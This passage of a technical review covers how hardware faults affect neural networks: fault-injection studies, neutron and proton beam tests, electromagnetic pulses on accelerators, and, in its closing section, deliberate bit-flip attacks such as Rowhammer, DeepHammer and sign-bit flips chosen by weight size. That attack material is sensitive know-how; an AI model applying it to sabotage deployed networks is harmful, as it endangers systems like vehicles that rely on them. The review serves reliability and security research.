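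| AlexNet | Photos, 1,000 labels | 8-bit integer | Activations | 0.80% |
| ShuffleNet / SqueezeNet | Photos, 1,000 labels | 8-bit integer | Activations | 0.70% / 0.35% |
| GoogleNet / ResNet-50 | Photos, 1,000 labels | 8-bit integer | Activations | 0.30% / 0.25% |
| VGG-19 | Photos, 1,000 labels | 8-bit integer | Activations | 0.15% |
| VGG-16 | Photos, 1,000 labels | 32-bit fixed point | Activations | 1.04% |
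| AlexNet | Photos, 10 labels | 32-bit fixed point | Activations | 0.32% |
| VGG-11 | Traffic signs | 32-bit fixed point | Activations | 0.10% |
| DAVE / Comma.ai | Driving | 32-bit fixed point | Activations | 0.12% / 0.09% |
| A DriveWorks model | Object detection for driving | Not stated | Latches and buffers | "Very low" |

The rows do not form a ranking because the experiments differ. For example, AlexNet appears more vulnerable with 8-bit integers than with 32-bit floating point, the opposite of what one would expect from the arithmetic. The integer experiment corrupted activations, while the floating-point experiment corrupted latches and buffers. A random flip is also four times as likely to hit the top bit of an 8-bit number as it is to hit any given bit of a 32-bit number.

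Li and colleagues call the networks "naturally highly resilient" because fewer than 2% of faults change the output. But they also say that their work disproved the old belief in resilience, because a single fault can cause a safety violation.

These results are compatible because the low percentages are averages over many bits that hardly ever matter and a few that often do, such as the 30th bit in CaffeNet. A safety standard also limits how many failures remain, regardless of how many faults are harmless.

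### Which wrong answers matter

A fault that changes a network's label for an object is not always dangerous. A car will still brake if it mistakes a bus for a cab, but it may not if it mistakes the bus for an albatross. In *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network*, Rahman, Laskar and Li sorted labels into groups according to how a car should react, such as people, large animals, two-wheelers, four-wheelers and buildings. They counted a misclassification as safety-critical if it moved a safety-relevant object into another group, such as a boy into the group for cars or for household objects. They counted mistaking a flower for a boy as harmless because it would only make the car overcautious. This is lenient, because a driver behind may not expect the car to brake.

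They tested 30 trained models, of which 12 classified ImageNet photos (1,000 labels), 13 classified the smaller images of CIFAR-100 (100 labels) and 5 classified traffic signs. For each model, they injected 3,000 random flips into layer outputs on images that the model classified correctly without faults, and did the same on images it misclassified without faults.

In the ImageNet models, between 1 and 4 per cent of the faults changed the label, and on average 26 per cent of those changes were safety-critical. Less than 10 per cent of the mistakes the same models made without any fault were safety-critical. For CIFAR-100, the two shares were about 37 and 20 per cent. Rahman and colleagues reported ratios between the shares of 4.1 for ImageNet and 2.3 for CIFAR-100, and concluded that hardware faults affect safety more than ordinary inaccuracy does. The broad pattern held when they grouped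 the ImageNet labels differently.

That conclusion needs care, because the ratios compare shares of misclassifications and not numbers of them. ResNet-50, for example, misclassified about 25 per cent of the ImageNet photos with no fault present. If 7 per cent of those mistakes are critical, the healthy network makes a critical mistake on about 1.8 per cent of images. A fault changed its label in 1.67 per cent of runs on correctly classified images, and if 26 per cent of those changes are critical, the chance of a critical error is about 0.4 per cent *per fault*. So even a chip that suffered a fault in every frame would add fewer critical errors than the network makes anyway, and real faults are far rarer than that. (A better network would narrow the gap. The traffic-sign models were wrong on only 1 to 2.5 per cent of images.)

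A better reason to take the faults seriously is that a transient fault leaves nothing to reproduce, whereas an ordinary mistake is repeatable, so developers can find it in testing and try to train it away. Faults also cause worse errors. Only about 30 per cent of the ImageNet test photos belonged to the safety-relevant groups, so a critical share of 26 per cent suggests that when a fault changed the label of such an object, it nearly always moved it to the wrong group. A faulty network seems to choose labels almost at random, while a healthy one confuses similar objects, such as a bus and a streetcar.

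The critical shares for individual models, which ranged from 10 to 38 per cent, are less reliable. ResNet-50's 1.67 per cent represents only 50 changed labels, so its critical share is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

Rahman and colleagues also found that faults in the first and last layers were more likely to cause critical errors than faults in the middle layers. In AlexNet, by contrast, the first layers were the safest. One probable reason is that AlexNet's normalization shrinks unusually large values. Most newer image networks normalize with constants fixed during training, so their normalization does not shrink such values.

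### Several faults at once

The assumption of one fault per run does not hold where radiation is intense, or where flipped weights accumulate because nobody reloads the model. Vinck, Jonckers and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training*, tested two quantized networks, a small handwritten-digit classifier and MobileNetV2 with ten photo categories. Before each inference, their software randomly chose a set number of bits across the whole network, then flipped each one when the calculation reached it. As the number of flips rose, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten categories.

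With only one kind of value corrupted at a time, the 32-bit biases and running totals were more sensitive than the 8-bit weights and activations at the same fault rate, which supports the earlier point about wide numbers in quantized networks. The software chose new bits to corrupt for every inference, so the experiment represents heavy radiation better than a slow build-up of bad weights. It also assumed that the control logic was protected and that each particle flips only one bit.

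Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, came closer to simulating accumulating damage by permanently setting more and more of the weights in a small digit classifier to zero. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples lost accuracy sooner than ordinary ones, and the gap became clear once more than 20 per cent of the weights had failed. Adversarial training may therefore make a network more sensitive to faulty hardware. The evidence is thin, though, because a weight stuck at zero is mild compared with a flipped exponent bit, and results varied widely with the choice of weights. With 40 per cent of the weights at zero, one version's accuracy averaged 70 per cent over five runs, with a standard deviation of 31 points.

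### Language models

An image classifier gives one answer per image and handles each image independently. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so one wrong token can cause errors in the rest of the answer.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into the weights and activations of three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters. The models ran in 16-bit floating point on thirteen sets of test questions. In multiple-choice tests, the timing of the fault mattered because the first token usually determines the answer. Flipping a bit in an activation while the models produced that token lowered average accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 83.71 to 79.47 per cent. The same kind of flip at a later step had no effect on the score. For tasks with long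 answers, corrupted weights often did more damage than corrupted activations, because a corrupted weight affects every remaining token. On HumanEval, a programming test, weight faults from the first token onwards lowered average accuracy from 42.43 to 37.43 per cent.

These losses are large compared with the figure of about 0.3 per cent in the table for image classifiers with 16-bit numbers, although the comparison is rough because the faults struck in different places. If anything, a loss of accuracy understates how many answers changed, since a fault can also turn a wrong answer into a right one.

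Huang and colleagues report that the models partly correct errors in their early and middle layers. This seems to contradict Ko and colleagues' suggestion that a language model's structure helps errors persist, but the results show only a modest correction. Without faults, Phi, the smallest of the three models, scored 85.20 per cent on a set of science questions. Faults in any of its first 29 blocks of layers reduced this to between 81.26 and 82.21 per cent, and faults in the last three blocks reduced it to just over 80 per cent. Most of the loss therefore occurred even when many layers remained after the fault to correct it.

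In one of the stranger kinds of failure, DeepSeek's model, which was trained mainly on English and Chinese, sometimes switched from English to Chinese in the middle of its work.

Chai and colleagues instead injected faults at the instruction level, into six smaller language models running on an Nvidia A100 processor. The share of runs that ended abnormally rose from 21.7 per cent with one flipped bit per run to 85.6 per cent with eight. Faults need not reinforce one another to produce this increase. If each fault independently has a 21.7 per cent chance of spoiling a run, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.783⁸, or about 86 per cent.

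The 21.7 per cent is also not comparable with the figure of about 1 per cent for image classifiers, because it includes crashes and because Chai and colleagues counted any changed token as a silent corruption, even if the answer still meant the same. As they added faults, crashes increased much faster than silent corruptions, probably because many runs crashed before producing a wrong answer.

Flips in almost any bit position could crash the program, because registers often hold memory addresses and a small change to an address can make it point to a forbidden location. Silent corruptions, by contrast, came mostly from flips in bit 30, the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point number. Flipping that bit silently corrupted up to about 24 per cent of runs, compared with less than 1 per cent for the low-order bits.

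Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent corruptions through the machine code. In 89 per cent, the fault corrupted a number; for example, one bit flip turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. In the other 11 per cent, it corrupted an address, so the processor read or wrote the wrong place in memory. In one such case, the processor calculated the right value but stored it in the wrong location. Application-level injection, which only changes weights and activations, would not produce that kind of error.

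### The dispute over where to inject

Researchers still disagree about how much this matters in practice, especially when injection results are used to choose a protection. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera et al., 2024) compared three software protections at the instruction and application levels. All three (Ranger, Swap ReLU6 and Adaptive Clipper) limit how large activations can become. The instruction-level tests simulated a permanently stuck bit in a graphics processor's registers or arithmetic units and measured how often it changed a value. The application-level tests flipped random bits in weights or activations at similar rates, so that the amount of corruption was comparable.

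The table gives the accuracy of two of their networks at the higher of two fault rates:

| Network | Where the faults were | No protection | Adaptive Clipper | Swap ReLU6 | Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | Weights | 66.56% | 72.45% | 81.63% | 69.37% |
| MobileNetV2 | Activations | 67.36% | 51.28% | 58.66% | 68.08% |
| MobileNetV2 | Arithmetic units | 34.32% | 49.11% | 60.63% | 68.47% |
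| ResNet-18 | Weights | 30.66% | 41.26% | 30.64% | 43.92% |
| ResNet-18 | Activations | 73.99% | 75.96% | 70.97% | 80.37% |
| ResNet-18 | Arithmetic units | 67.27% | 50.35% | 71.70% | 42.53% |

On ResNet-18, Ranger ranked first when faults were injected at the application level, in either weights or activations, so an engineer who tested only at that level would choose it. But it ranked last when the faults were in the arithmetic units, where it did much worse than no protection. On MobileNetV2, Swap ReLU6 ranked first for faults in the weights, and Ranger ranked first for faults in the activations or the arithmetic units. For that network, the choice between weights and activations therefore mattered as much as the level of injection.

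Esposito and colleagues conclude that application-level tests are misleading. Their general conclusion is convincing, but the details are shaky. They identify different options as best in their discussion of the results and in their conclusion, and they report accuracies without margins of error. Ranger's sharp drop in accuracy in ResNet-18 also disappears at the lower fault rate, where Ranger was again the best of the four options.

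There are still good reasons for rankings to change. A random bit flip in a weight tends to cause either a negligible error or an enormous one, and limiting the activations catches the enormous ones. A stuck bit in an arithmetic unit repeats its error in every calculation that passes through the unit, and many of the results may be wrong but within the limits. The instructions that enforce the limits may also run on the faulty unit. Limiting activations also cannot prevent a crash caused by a bad address. In MobileNetV2, up to 47.5 per cent of the register faults caused a crash or hang, which never happened in the application-level tests.

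Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, went further down, to the circuit itself. They used an AMD accelerator built on a reconfigurable chip, whose circuits depend on the contents of a configuration memory. Flipping a bit there can rewire part of the accelerator, and the change lasts until someone rewrites the memory. They tested fourteen image classifiers with 5,000 such faults each, and ran 500 images for every fault. For comparison, they injected faults into the weights and activations of the same networks in software:

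| Effect over 500 images | Accelerator circuit | Weights, in software | Activations, in software |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change at all | 86.07% | 0.13% | 22.76% |
| Scores change, labels do not | 0.28% | 50.14% | 58.02% |
| Up to 10% of labels change | 5.92% | 24.51% | 12.68% |
| More than 10% of labels change | 6.61% | 25.22% | 6.54% |
| Crash or hang | 1.12% | 0% | 0% |

Buccellato and colleagues conclude that software injection underestimates the impact of faults, but their figures suggest the opposite for an average fault. Only 12.5 per cent of the circuit faults changed any label, against about 50 per cent of the weight faults and 19 per cent of the activation faults injected in software. The circuit faults look worse only if one counts just those that had an effect, nearly half of which changed more than 10 per cent of the labels.

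The two sets of experiments differed in number format as well as in the place of injection. The accelerator used 8-bit integers, and the software runs used 32-bit floating point. Many configuration bits control nothing that the accelerator uses, which explains much of the 86 per cent. The figures for weights are also a poor basis for comparison, because a quarter of random weight flips reportedly changed more than 10 per cent of the labels, and that share should be much smaller if usually only one bit in 32 is dangerous.

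All fourteen networks received the same 5,000 circuit faults, and the mix of outcomes was similar in each. When faults were injected in software, the outcomes varied widely between networks. If this holds for other accelerators, picking a network because it did well in application-level tests may bring little benefit on a real chip.

Application-level injection remains so common because it is faster. Each circuit fault took about 10.5 seconds to inject, mostly to reconfigure the chip, compared with 2.8 seconds in software. Chai and colleagues needed about 1,750 hours of processor time for their main experiments even though they tested each task on a single question or passage, so the differences they found between tasks may only reflect the choice of sample. Application-level injection is probably adequate for faults that begin in stored weights or activations, a possibility that Buccellato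 and colleagues allow for, but it is poorly suited to testing faults in control logic, address calculations or wiring.

### From a percentage to a failure rate

Every percentage in these studies is the chance of harm *once a fault has occurred*, so it supplies only the last factor in the FIT formula. The fault rate used with it has to be for the same kind of fault that the researchers injected, which differs between studies. Chai and colleagues flipped bits in registers that an instruction was about to read. Multiplying their 21.7 per cent by the upset rate of all the registers on the chip would overstate the danger, because at any moment many registers hold nothing that the program still needs. Buccellato and colleagues' figures apply to flips in configuration memory, which many accelerators do not have.

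Buccellato and colleagues recorded a misclassification if a fault changed the label of even one of 500 images, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those of studies that ran one image per fault.

The missing fault rates have to come from physical measurements, such as those that researchers make by placing working chips in a particle beam.

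## Particle beams and electromagnetic pulses on real chips

In a beam test, researchers run a neural network on a real chip, expose the chip to a stream of particles and count the errors to measure its failure rate.

### From a neutron beam to a failure rate

Beam tests of equipment used on the ground use neutrons. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) used two beams, at ChipIR in England and Los Alamos in the United States. The neutrons have a mix of energies similar to that of natural ones, but about 3.5 million arrive per square centimetre per second, compared with about 13 per *hour* at sea level. One minute in the beam delivers as many neutrons as about 1,840 years at sea level.

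The chip processes the same images again and again, and software compares each output with a fault-free reference. The researchers then calculate

σ = number of errors ÷ neutrons per cm²

FIT = σ × 13 × 10⁹

The cross-section, σ, is the area of an imaginary target that produces an error every time a neutron hits it. Suppose a chip makes 100 errors in 24 hours of beam time, while about 3 × 10¹¹ neutrons cross each square centimetre. Then σ is 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ cm² and the failure rate is 4.3 FIT, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±20 per cent. In an aircraft, where the upset rate can be several hundred times higher, the failure rate could exceed 1,000 FIT.

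The measured rate combines the raw upset rate, the amount of storage and the chance that an upset matters, so nobody has to estimate them separately. But the scaling works only if errors occur one at a time, as they would in the field. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues therefore kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs. They also needed automatic recovery from crashes, so one program restarted the software when it stopped responding, and a remote switch cut the power when the whole computer froze.

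Neutrons reach every part of the chip, including schedulers, control logic and undocumented circuits, whereas an injection tool can corrupt only what its software can reach. But a beam test shows only the output. If a pedestrian disappears from the list of detected objects, the researchers cannot tell whether the neutron hit a buffer, a multiplier or the scheduler. Beam tests are also expensive, slow and hard to reproduce, as *NPU-Aware Fault Injection and Statistical Sensitivity Analysis for CNN Reliability Evaluation* (2026) points out.

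The results also depend on which other components the beam hits. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) cites a test in which a Jetson, Nvidia's small computer for robots and vehicles, produced persistent output errors when the beam covered its main memory. According to slides from Nvidia, other components fail when a complete PC is in the beam, so the company also uses special test chips. It uses the measured rates to decide how much error-correcting logic to include in a design.

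### Object detection on graphics processors

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested two of Nvidia's data-centre processors, the K40 and the newer V100. The K40 ran two object detectors, YOLOv1 and Faster R-CNN, and an image classifier, ResNet. The V100 ran a later detector, YOLOv3, in 16-bit and 32-bit floating point. Each network spent at least 24 hours in the beam, not counting setup and recovery from crashes.

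They counted a silent error as critical if it changed the detections or the classification even partly, and as tolerable if it changed only the underlying numerical values. To protect commercially sensitive information, they published the rates only relative to one another, so readers can't check these processors against an absolute limit such as 10 FIT.

Crashes and hangs were more common than silent errors in every configuration. Rech reported the same pattern for the Tegra X1, an embedded processor. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute the crashes largely to frequent synchronization between the graphics processor and its host computer. Faster R-CNN and ResNet synchronize much more often than YOLOv1. Their crash rates were up to five times YOLOv1's, and their silent error rates were more than ten times YOLOv1's.

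The effect of error-correcting code is the most striking result and also the hardest to interpret. In plain matrix multiplication, which makes up 70 to 86 per cent of the networks' operations, ECC reduced silent errors about tenfold. In the networks on the K40, the reported reductions were much smaller, and the share of critical errors rose sharply:

| Network | Reported cut in silent errors | Critical share, ECC off | Critical share, ECC on |
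|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 21% | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.6% | 5% | 25% |
| ResNet | 22% | 8% | 16% |

These numbers are difficult to reconcile. Without ECC, 100 silent errors in YOLOv1 would include 8 critical ones. A 21 per cent cut would leave 79 errors, 61 per cent of them critical, or 48. ECC would then have increased critical errors sixfold, which is hard to explain for a code that only repairs memory or stops the program. A tenfold cut would leave 10 errors, about 6 of them critical, which fits the paper's conclusion that ECC does little against critical errors. The percentages may also mean that silent errors fell *to* 21, 13.6 and 22 per cent of their former level. On any of these readings, ECC removes mostly harmless errors, but the remaining critical rate is uncertain.

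The V100's main memory is too close to the processor to keep out of the beam, so the researchers tested that chip only with ECC turned on. Critical errors made up 21 per cent of YOLOv3's silent errors in 16-bit format and 27 per cent in 32-bit format.

ECC also reduces availability. On the K40 it raised the networks' crash rate by up to 30 per cent, because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits that it cannot repair. Many designers would accept more crashes in exchange for fewer undetected errors, since a crash is visible.

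To find out why the critical share rises, the researchers checked which numbers in the matrix multiplications were wrong. One neutron usually corrupted several numbers, sometimes along a row or column and sometimes in a rectangular block. Memory faults produce single errors and lines, which ECC corrects. Blocks come from scheduling faults, when the processor sends part of the calculation to the wrong place or its parallel threads fail to synchronize. ECC does not cover the scheduling circuits, and a block of wrong numbers is more likely to change what the network detects.

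The failure rate also depends on the hardware a calculation uses. On the V100 without its dedicated matrix units, 32-bit multiplication had about twice the failure rate of 16-bit multiplication because it used about twice the resources. Using the dedicated units slightly reduced silent errors in 16-bit format but increased crashes in both formats.

### Can injected faults reproduce the beam results?

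Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues then tried to reproduce YOLOv3's critical errors with an instruction-level fault injector. They flipped single bits and replaced single results with random numbers. To imitate damage to a shared scheduler, they also replaced results with random numbers or zeros across a whole warp, a group of 32 threads that a graphics processor runs together.

Injecting random numbers across a warp caused critical errors in 45.7 per cent of injections in 16-bit format and 50.1 per cent in 32-bit format. Single bit flips caused them far less often. A mixture of all four fault types produced a critical-error rate close to that measured under the beam. This was 3.53 times the rate from single flips in 16-bit format and 8.66 times in 32-bit format. The researchers conclude that injecting only single flips seriously underestimates the danger.

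The match is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers injected 2,000 faults of each type, so all four types had equal weight, though real faults may not occur equally often. Warp-wide random values alone would have given nearly twice the mixture's critical rate, and single flips alone a small fraction of it, so some choice of weights could match almost any beam result between those two rates. The researchers also injected faults only on images that had produced critical errors in the beam, which probably raised the injected rate.

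*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes more than three million simulator hours of fault injection into the individual logic gates of a modern graphics processor. When a fault corrupted a result, it usually flipped more than one bit. Gate-level simulation can therefore also produce the multi-bit errors seen in beam experiments.

### Chips built for neural networks

Dedicated accelerators fail differently. Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*, tested Google's small USB accelerator, which calculates with 8-bit integers. Their networks were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare every patch with every other. The tests lasted more than 266 hours, equivalent to about 29 million years of natural exposure. (The paper says 258 billion years, which is evidently the number of hours.)

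Silent errors were much more common than crashes in this test, partly because the host computer, which runs the accelerator's drivers, was outside the beam. In a vehicle, neutrons would strike the host as well.

Few of the silent errors changed the label, and when one did, the correct label was usually still among the top five. But the larger of two standard transformers had 5.31 times the silent error rate of the smaller one, while its accuracy was 97 per cent rather than 93. The researchers attribute the higher error rate to the number of attention heads, the units that compare patches, because enlarging individual heads made almost no difference.

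To get around the beam's main limitation, Coelho and colleagues also irradiated parts of the transformers separately, recorded the corrupted outputs, and inserted those errors into complete networks in software. The transformer layers, which do most of the computation, produced the most errors, but these rarely changed the label. In the patch embedding, the brief first step that turns the image into patches, 15 per cent of the silent errors changed the label in the smaller network and 20 per cent in the larger one. Running this step twice would help protect against such errors while adding little computation.

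Coelho and colleagues suggest that residual connections make later errors less harmful, because each layer adds its result to data that is still correct. For language models, Ko and colleagues instead describe the same connections as carrying errors forward. The number format may explain the difference, since the Coral's 8-bit integers cannot grow large enough to overwhelm the correct data.

Coelho, Sadati and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inside the Box*, exposed Google's tensor processing units to neutrons, protons and heavy ions, gathering the equivalent of 104 million years of natural exposure. The faults corrupted rectangular regions of a layer's output, much like the blocks corrupted on graphics processors. Tensor processing units have a different architecture, so Nvidia's scheduler is not the only cause of multiple errors.

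Google has also tested Trillium, a large data-centre accelerator, for possible use in satellites. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) exposed the chip to protons, the main hazard in the planned orbit. While running a transformer, the chip produced a silent error about once per 17 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) and crashed about once per 5,000 rad. That is nearly 300 silent errors per crash, the reverse of the pattern on graphics processors.

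The ratio of silent errors to visible failures depends on which failures count as visible. About once per 44 rad, the chip's high-speed memory reported an error that its ECC could not repair. The host's processor and memory each caused a crash or reboot about once per 400 to 450 rad. If all of these count, the ratio is only about two to one.

These results also allow a rough estimate of the error rate at sea level, because fast protons and fast neutrons usually upset chips at similar rates. If that holds here, Trillium's cross-section of 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² implies about 80 to 120 FIT, roughly ten times the strictest limit for a car chip. Trillium is far larger than the accelerators in cars, and some of its silent errors would not change an answer, but at that rate a designer could not simply put such a chip in a vehicle.

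### Electromagnetic pulses on the Neural Compute Stick 2

Electromagnetic pulses, unlike neutron tests, can be aimed at one part of a chip. Kučerák and colleagues used single pulses to study how Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 fails when running the image classifiers ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-11.

The researchers first ran about 16,000 trials in which an optimization program searched for pulses that changed accuracy. They found two sensitive areas on opposite sides of the chip, and pulses between these areas mostly made the device hang. They then ran 1,536 trials on one of the sensitive areas, using 512 images in each. For each network, the pulse came during inference in 256 trials and one second before inference in another 256.

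The researchers sorted the outcomes into four classes. In the first, accuracy stayed within 1 percentage point of normal. In the second, it changed by between 1 and 50 points. In the third, it fell by more than 50 points and did not recover until the researchers reloaded the model. In the fourth, the device failed and needed a power cycle.

| Network | Timing of pulse | No measured change | Minor change | Lasting collapse | Device failure |
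|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | During inference | 57.0% | 0.4% | 23.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet-50 | During inference | 47.7% | 2.7% | 30.9% | 18.8% |
| VGG-11 | During inference | 25.0% | 16.0% | 18.8% | 40.2% |
| ResNet-18 | While idle | 68.4% | 0% | 18.4% | 13.3% |
| ResNet-50 | While idle | 53.9% | 0% | 26.6% | 19.5% |
| VGG-11 | While idle | 35.5% | 23.4% | 29.3% | 11.7% |

After a collapse, accuracy was below 5 per cent, compared with 71 to 78 per cent normally, but the device still returned answers without an error message. At 40 frames per second, an hour-long collapse would affect 144,000 frames.

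The researchers recorded the full output for 22 of the ResNet-50 collapses. In 12 of them, some scores reached the largest value the device could represent and every image received the same label. That label differed from one collapse to the next, even though the pulse settings were identical. In the other 10, the scores looked normal, so a simple check for extreme scores would miss the collapse. The network produced only about 350 different labels in these cases, instead of about 640, and its labels matched the healthy network's on roughly 23 per cent of images.

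Reloading the model fixed every collapse, so the damage may have been in the weights, the compiled instructions or the accelerator's settings, all of which the device loads with the model. The researchers could not tell which. They also could not link a fault to a particular layer, because the timing of the pulse varied by milliseconds.

Kučerák and colleagues propose that designers could improve reliability by choosing a suitable network, but the table only weakly supports this. VGG-11 collapsed least often when the pulse arrived during inference and most often when it arrived before inference, so the better choice would depend on when the disturbance occurs.

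The researchers warn against using their results to predict how often soft errors occur in service. The collapse rates of 18 to 31 per cent come from trials that each included a pulse, whereas a device in use may go for years without a comparable disturbance. The researchers also chose the hotspot because pulses there often changed accuracy and seldom caused hangs. When they aimed pulses at 2,750 random points with the device idle, only three (about 0.1 per cent) caused a clear collapse. All the figures come from one stick, and there was no equally long control run without pulses.

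The *kinds* of failure are more likely to carry over. In *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs*, Casey, Wyrwas and Austin (2022) exposed the same model of stick, and the Coral accelerator, to protons and heavy ions at several American facilities. They too saw hangs and persistent misclassifications. They estimated that heavy ions in interplanetary space would cause such a loss of function about every 12 days on the stick and about every 59 days on the Coral. At the highest heavy-ion setting, the Coral also developed stuck bits that survived a power cycle, which the pulses never caused on the stick.

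### Why real chips fail in more ways

Beam and injection experiments both show that most errors leave the network's decision unchanged, but their percentages have different denominators. For YOLOv1, 61 per cent of the errors that reached the output were critical, while the figure of about 1 per cent from many injection studies is a share of all injected faults, including those that had no effect. In both kinds of test, larger errors were more dangerous. In the complete transformers on the Coral, critical errors were larger on average than tolerable ones, as Li and colleagues had found in simulation.

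The methods differ most on crashes, because injectors that change only weights and activations almost never cause them. Fernandes dos Santos, Malde and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Findings on the Sources of Detected Unrecoverable Errors in GPUs*, found that illegal memory accesses caused some of the crashes in a neutron beam. Chai and colleagues' register faults also caused crashes through illegal memory accesses, so an injector that works at the level of machine instructions can reproduce such crashes.

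Multiple errors are rare in ordinary fault injection because the researcher chooses in advance to corrupt only one number, but a single fault in a shared circuit can corrupt dozens of numbers at once.

Injection experiments partly hide lasting corruption because most tools restore the correct values before the next run, so that each fault is tested on its own. Some studies leave a fault in place, as Buccellato and colleagues did for 500 images at a time. But a tool that corrupts only weights still doesn't reproduce damage to the loaded instructions and settings, which may have caused some of the collapses on the Neural Compute Stick.

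Researchers increasingly use beam results to decide which faults to inject. The injector in *Thinking Inside the Box* corrupts rectangular regions like those seen in beam tests, and it predicted failure rates within a factor of 1.7 on average. This is accurate enough to compare designs, but less useful when the predicted rate is near a legal or contractual limit, since a chip predicted to have a rate of 6 FIT could have a rate of 10.

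## Deliberate bit flips in simulation and on real machines

A random bit flip usually does little because only a small share of a network's bits are dangerous, but an attacker can look for those bits. In *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) flipped the sign bits of randomly chosen weights in 48 image classifiers, and many showed no consistent loss of accuracy even after 100,000 flips. When the researchers selected the weights, two flips removed 99.8 per cent of ResNet-50's accuracy.

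A failure rate in FIT is therefore of little use for assessing attacks, because it is based on an average over all bits and on the assumption that faults occur regardless of their consequences. To assess a deliberate attack, an engineer needs to know how many bit flips would cause the damage and whether an attacker could make those flips on that particular machine.

Many studies measure only the number of flips and the resulting loss of accuracy, using software to change the chosen bits as in any fault-injection experiment. Flipping the same bits in real memory is much harder. Rowhammer works only on weak cells, a weak cell may flip in only one direction (0 to 1 or 1 to 0), and the attacker has to get the victim's data stored in such cells.

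### From laser pulses to guided search

In 2018, in one of the first attacks on neural network hardware, Breier and others aimed a laser at the 8-bit microcontroller of an Arduino board while it ran a very small network. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the laser made the processor skip single instructions in the activation functions. Skipping one particular jump in ReLU, for example, could switch a neuron off regardless of its input. The attack took 5 to 15 faults and worked less well on networks with more neurons. It also required physical possession of the chip, because the packaging has to be opened for a laser to reach the silicon.

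In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied bit flips in the stored weights of 19 image classifiers, which an attacker might reach through software. In eight small digit classifiers, they flipped every bit of every parameter in turn. The same test on VGG-16 with 1,000 labels would have taken about 942 days, so in the largest networks they flipped only the top exponent bit in a sample of 20,000 parameters. All 19 networks had at least one parameter in which a single flip removed more than 90 per cent of the accuracy. In nearly all of them, 40 to 51 per cent of the parameters were vulnerable to a single flip that removed more than a tenth of the accuracy.

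That share is compatible with the much lower estimates of 1 to 3 per cent for random flips, because a parameter counts as vulnerable if even one of its 32 bits is dangerous. If half the parameters have one such bit, a random flip will hit a dangerous bit about 1.6 per cent of the time.

The vulnerable share is about half because ReLU removes large negative errors but not large positive ones, so flipping the top exponent bit does harm mainly in positive weights. When Hong and colleagues used an activation function that lets negative values through, the share in one digit classifier rose from 50 to 99 per cent.

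They then simulated a cloud service in which the attacker rents a virtual machine on the same physical computer as the victim. A "surgical" attacker could flip a chosen bit, while a "blind" one could not control where the flips landed. Accuracy fell by up to 99 per cent in these simulations, even when the attacker knew nothing about the network. Storing the weights as small integers seemed a good defence, since it reduced the share of vulnerable weights in a digit classifier from 50 per cent to 1 or 2 per cent.

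Also in 2019, Rakin, He and Fan showed that a systematic search could defeat quantized networks too. Their method estimates the harm of each possible flip from the network's gradients:

ΔL ≈ g × Δw

Here L is the network's error on a batch of test images, g is the rate at which that error grows as a weight increases, and Δw is the change the flip would make to that weight. The search selects the most harmful flip, applies it and recalculates, because each flip changes the effect of the next. According to Galil and colleagues, 11 flips found this way removed about 99.7 per cent of ResNet-50's accuracy, and random flipping would need far more to do the same.

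In 2020, Yao, Rakin and Fan used this kind of search to attack real memory. Their attack, DeepHammer, needed 23 flips by Galil and colleagues' count. The attacking program ran on the same computer as the victim, and it had to know every weight and be able to read the victim's model file. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the weights, because owners usually keep them secret. They also point out that earlier Rowhammer attacks on neural networks used DDR3, an older generation of memory.

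### Attacks that need fewer flips or less knowledge

Later researchers have tried to remove these requirements. Galil and colleagues dispensed with the test data and the search. They relied on the fact that flipping a sign bit changes a weight θ by 2θ. In a trained network the gradient is close to zero, so the harm depends mainly on the curvature H, which measures how sharply the error rises as the weight moves away from its trained value:

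ΔL ≈ ½ × (2θ)² × H = 2θ²H

If H is similar across a layer, flipping bits in the largest weights does the most damage. Flips in early layers also did more damage, because every later layer processes the error. With ten flips chosen this way, 43 of the 48 image classifiers lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy.

Object detectors were also vulnerable to sign flips. Average precision scores a detector from 0 to 1 on how well its boxes and labels match the real objects. One sign flip reduced this score from 0.38 to 0.01 for Mask R-CNN and from 0.33 to 0.05 for a version of YOLOv8. In one example, Mask R-CNN still outlined a dog correctly but mislabelled it, while YOLOv8 missed the dog and reported a bird on its tail. A sign flip doesn't change a weight's magnitude, so a check for unusually large weights would not detect it.

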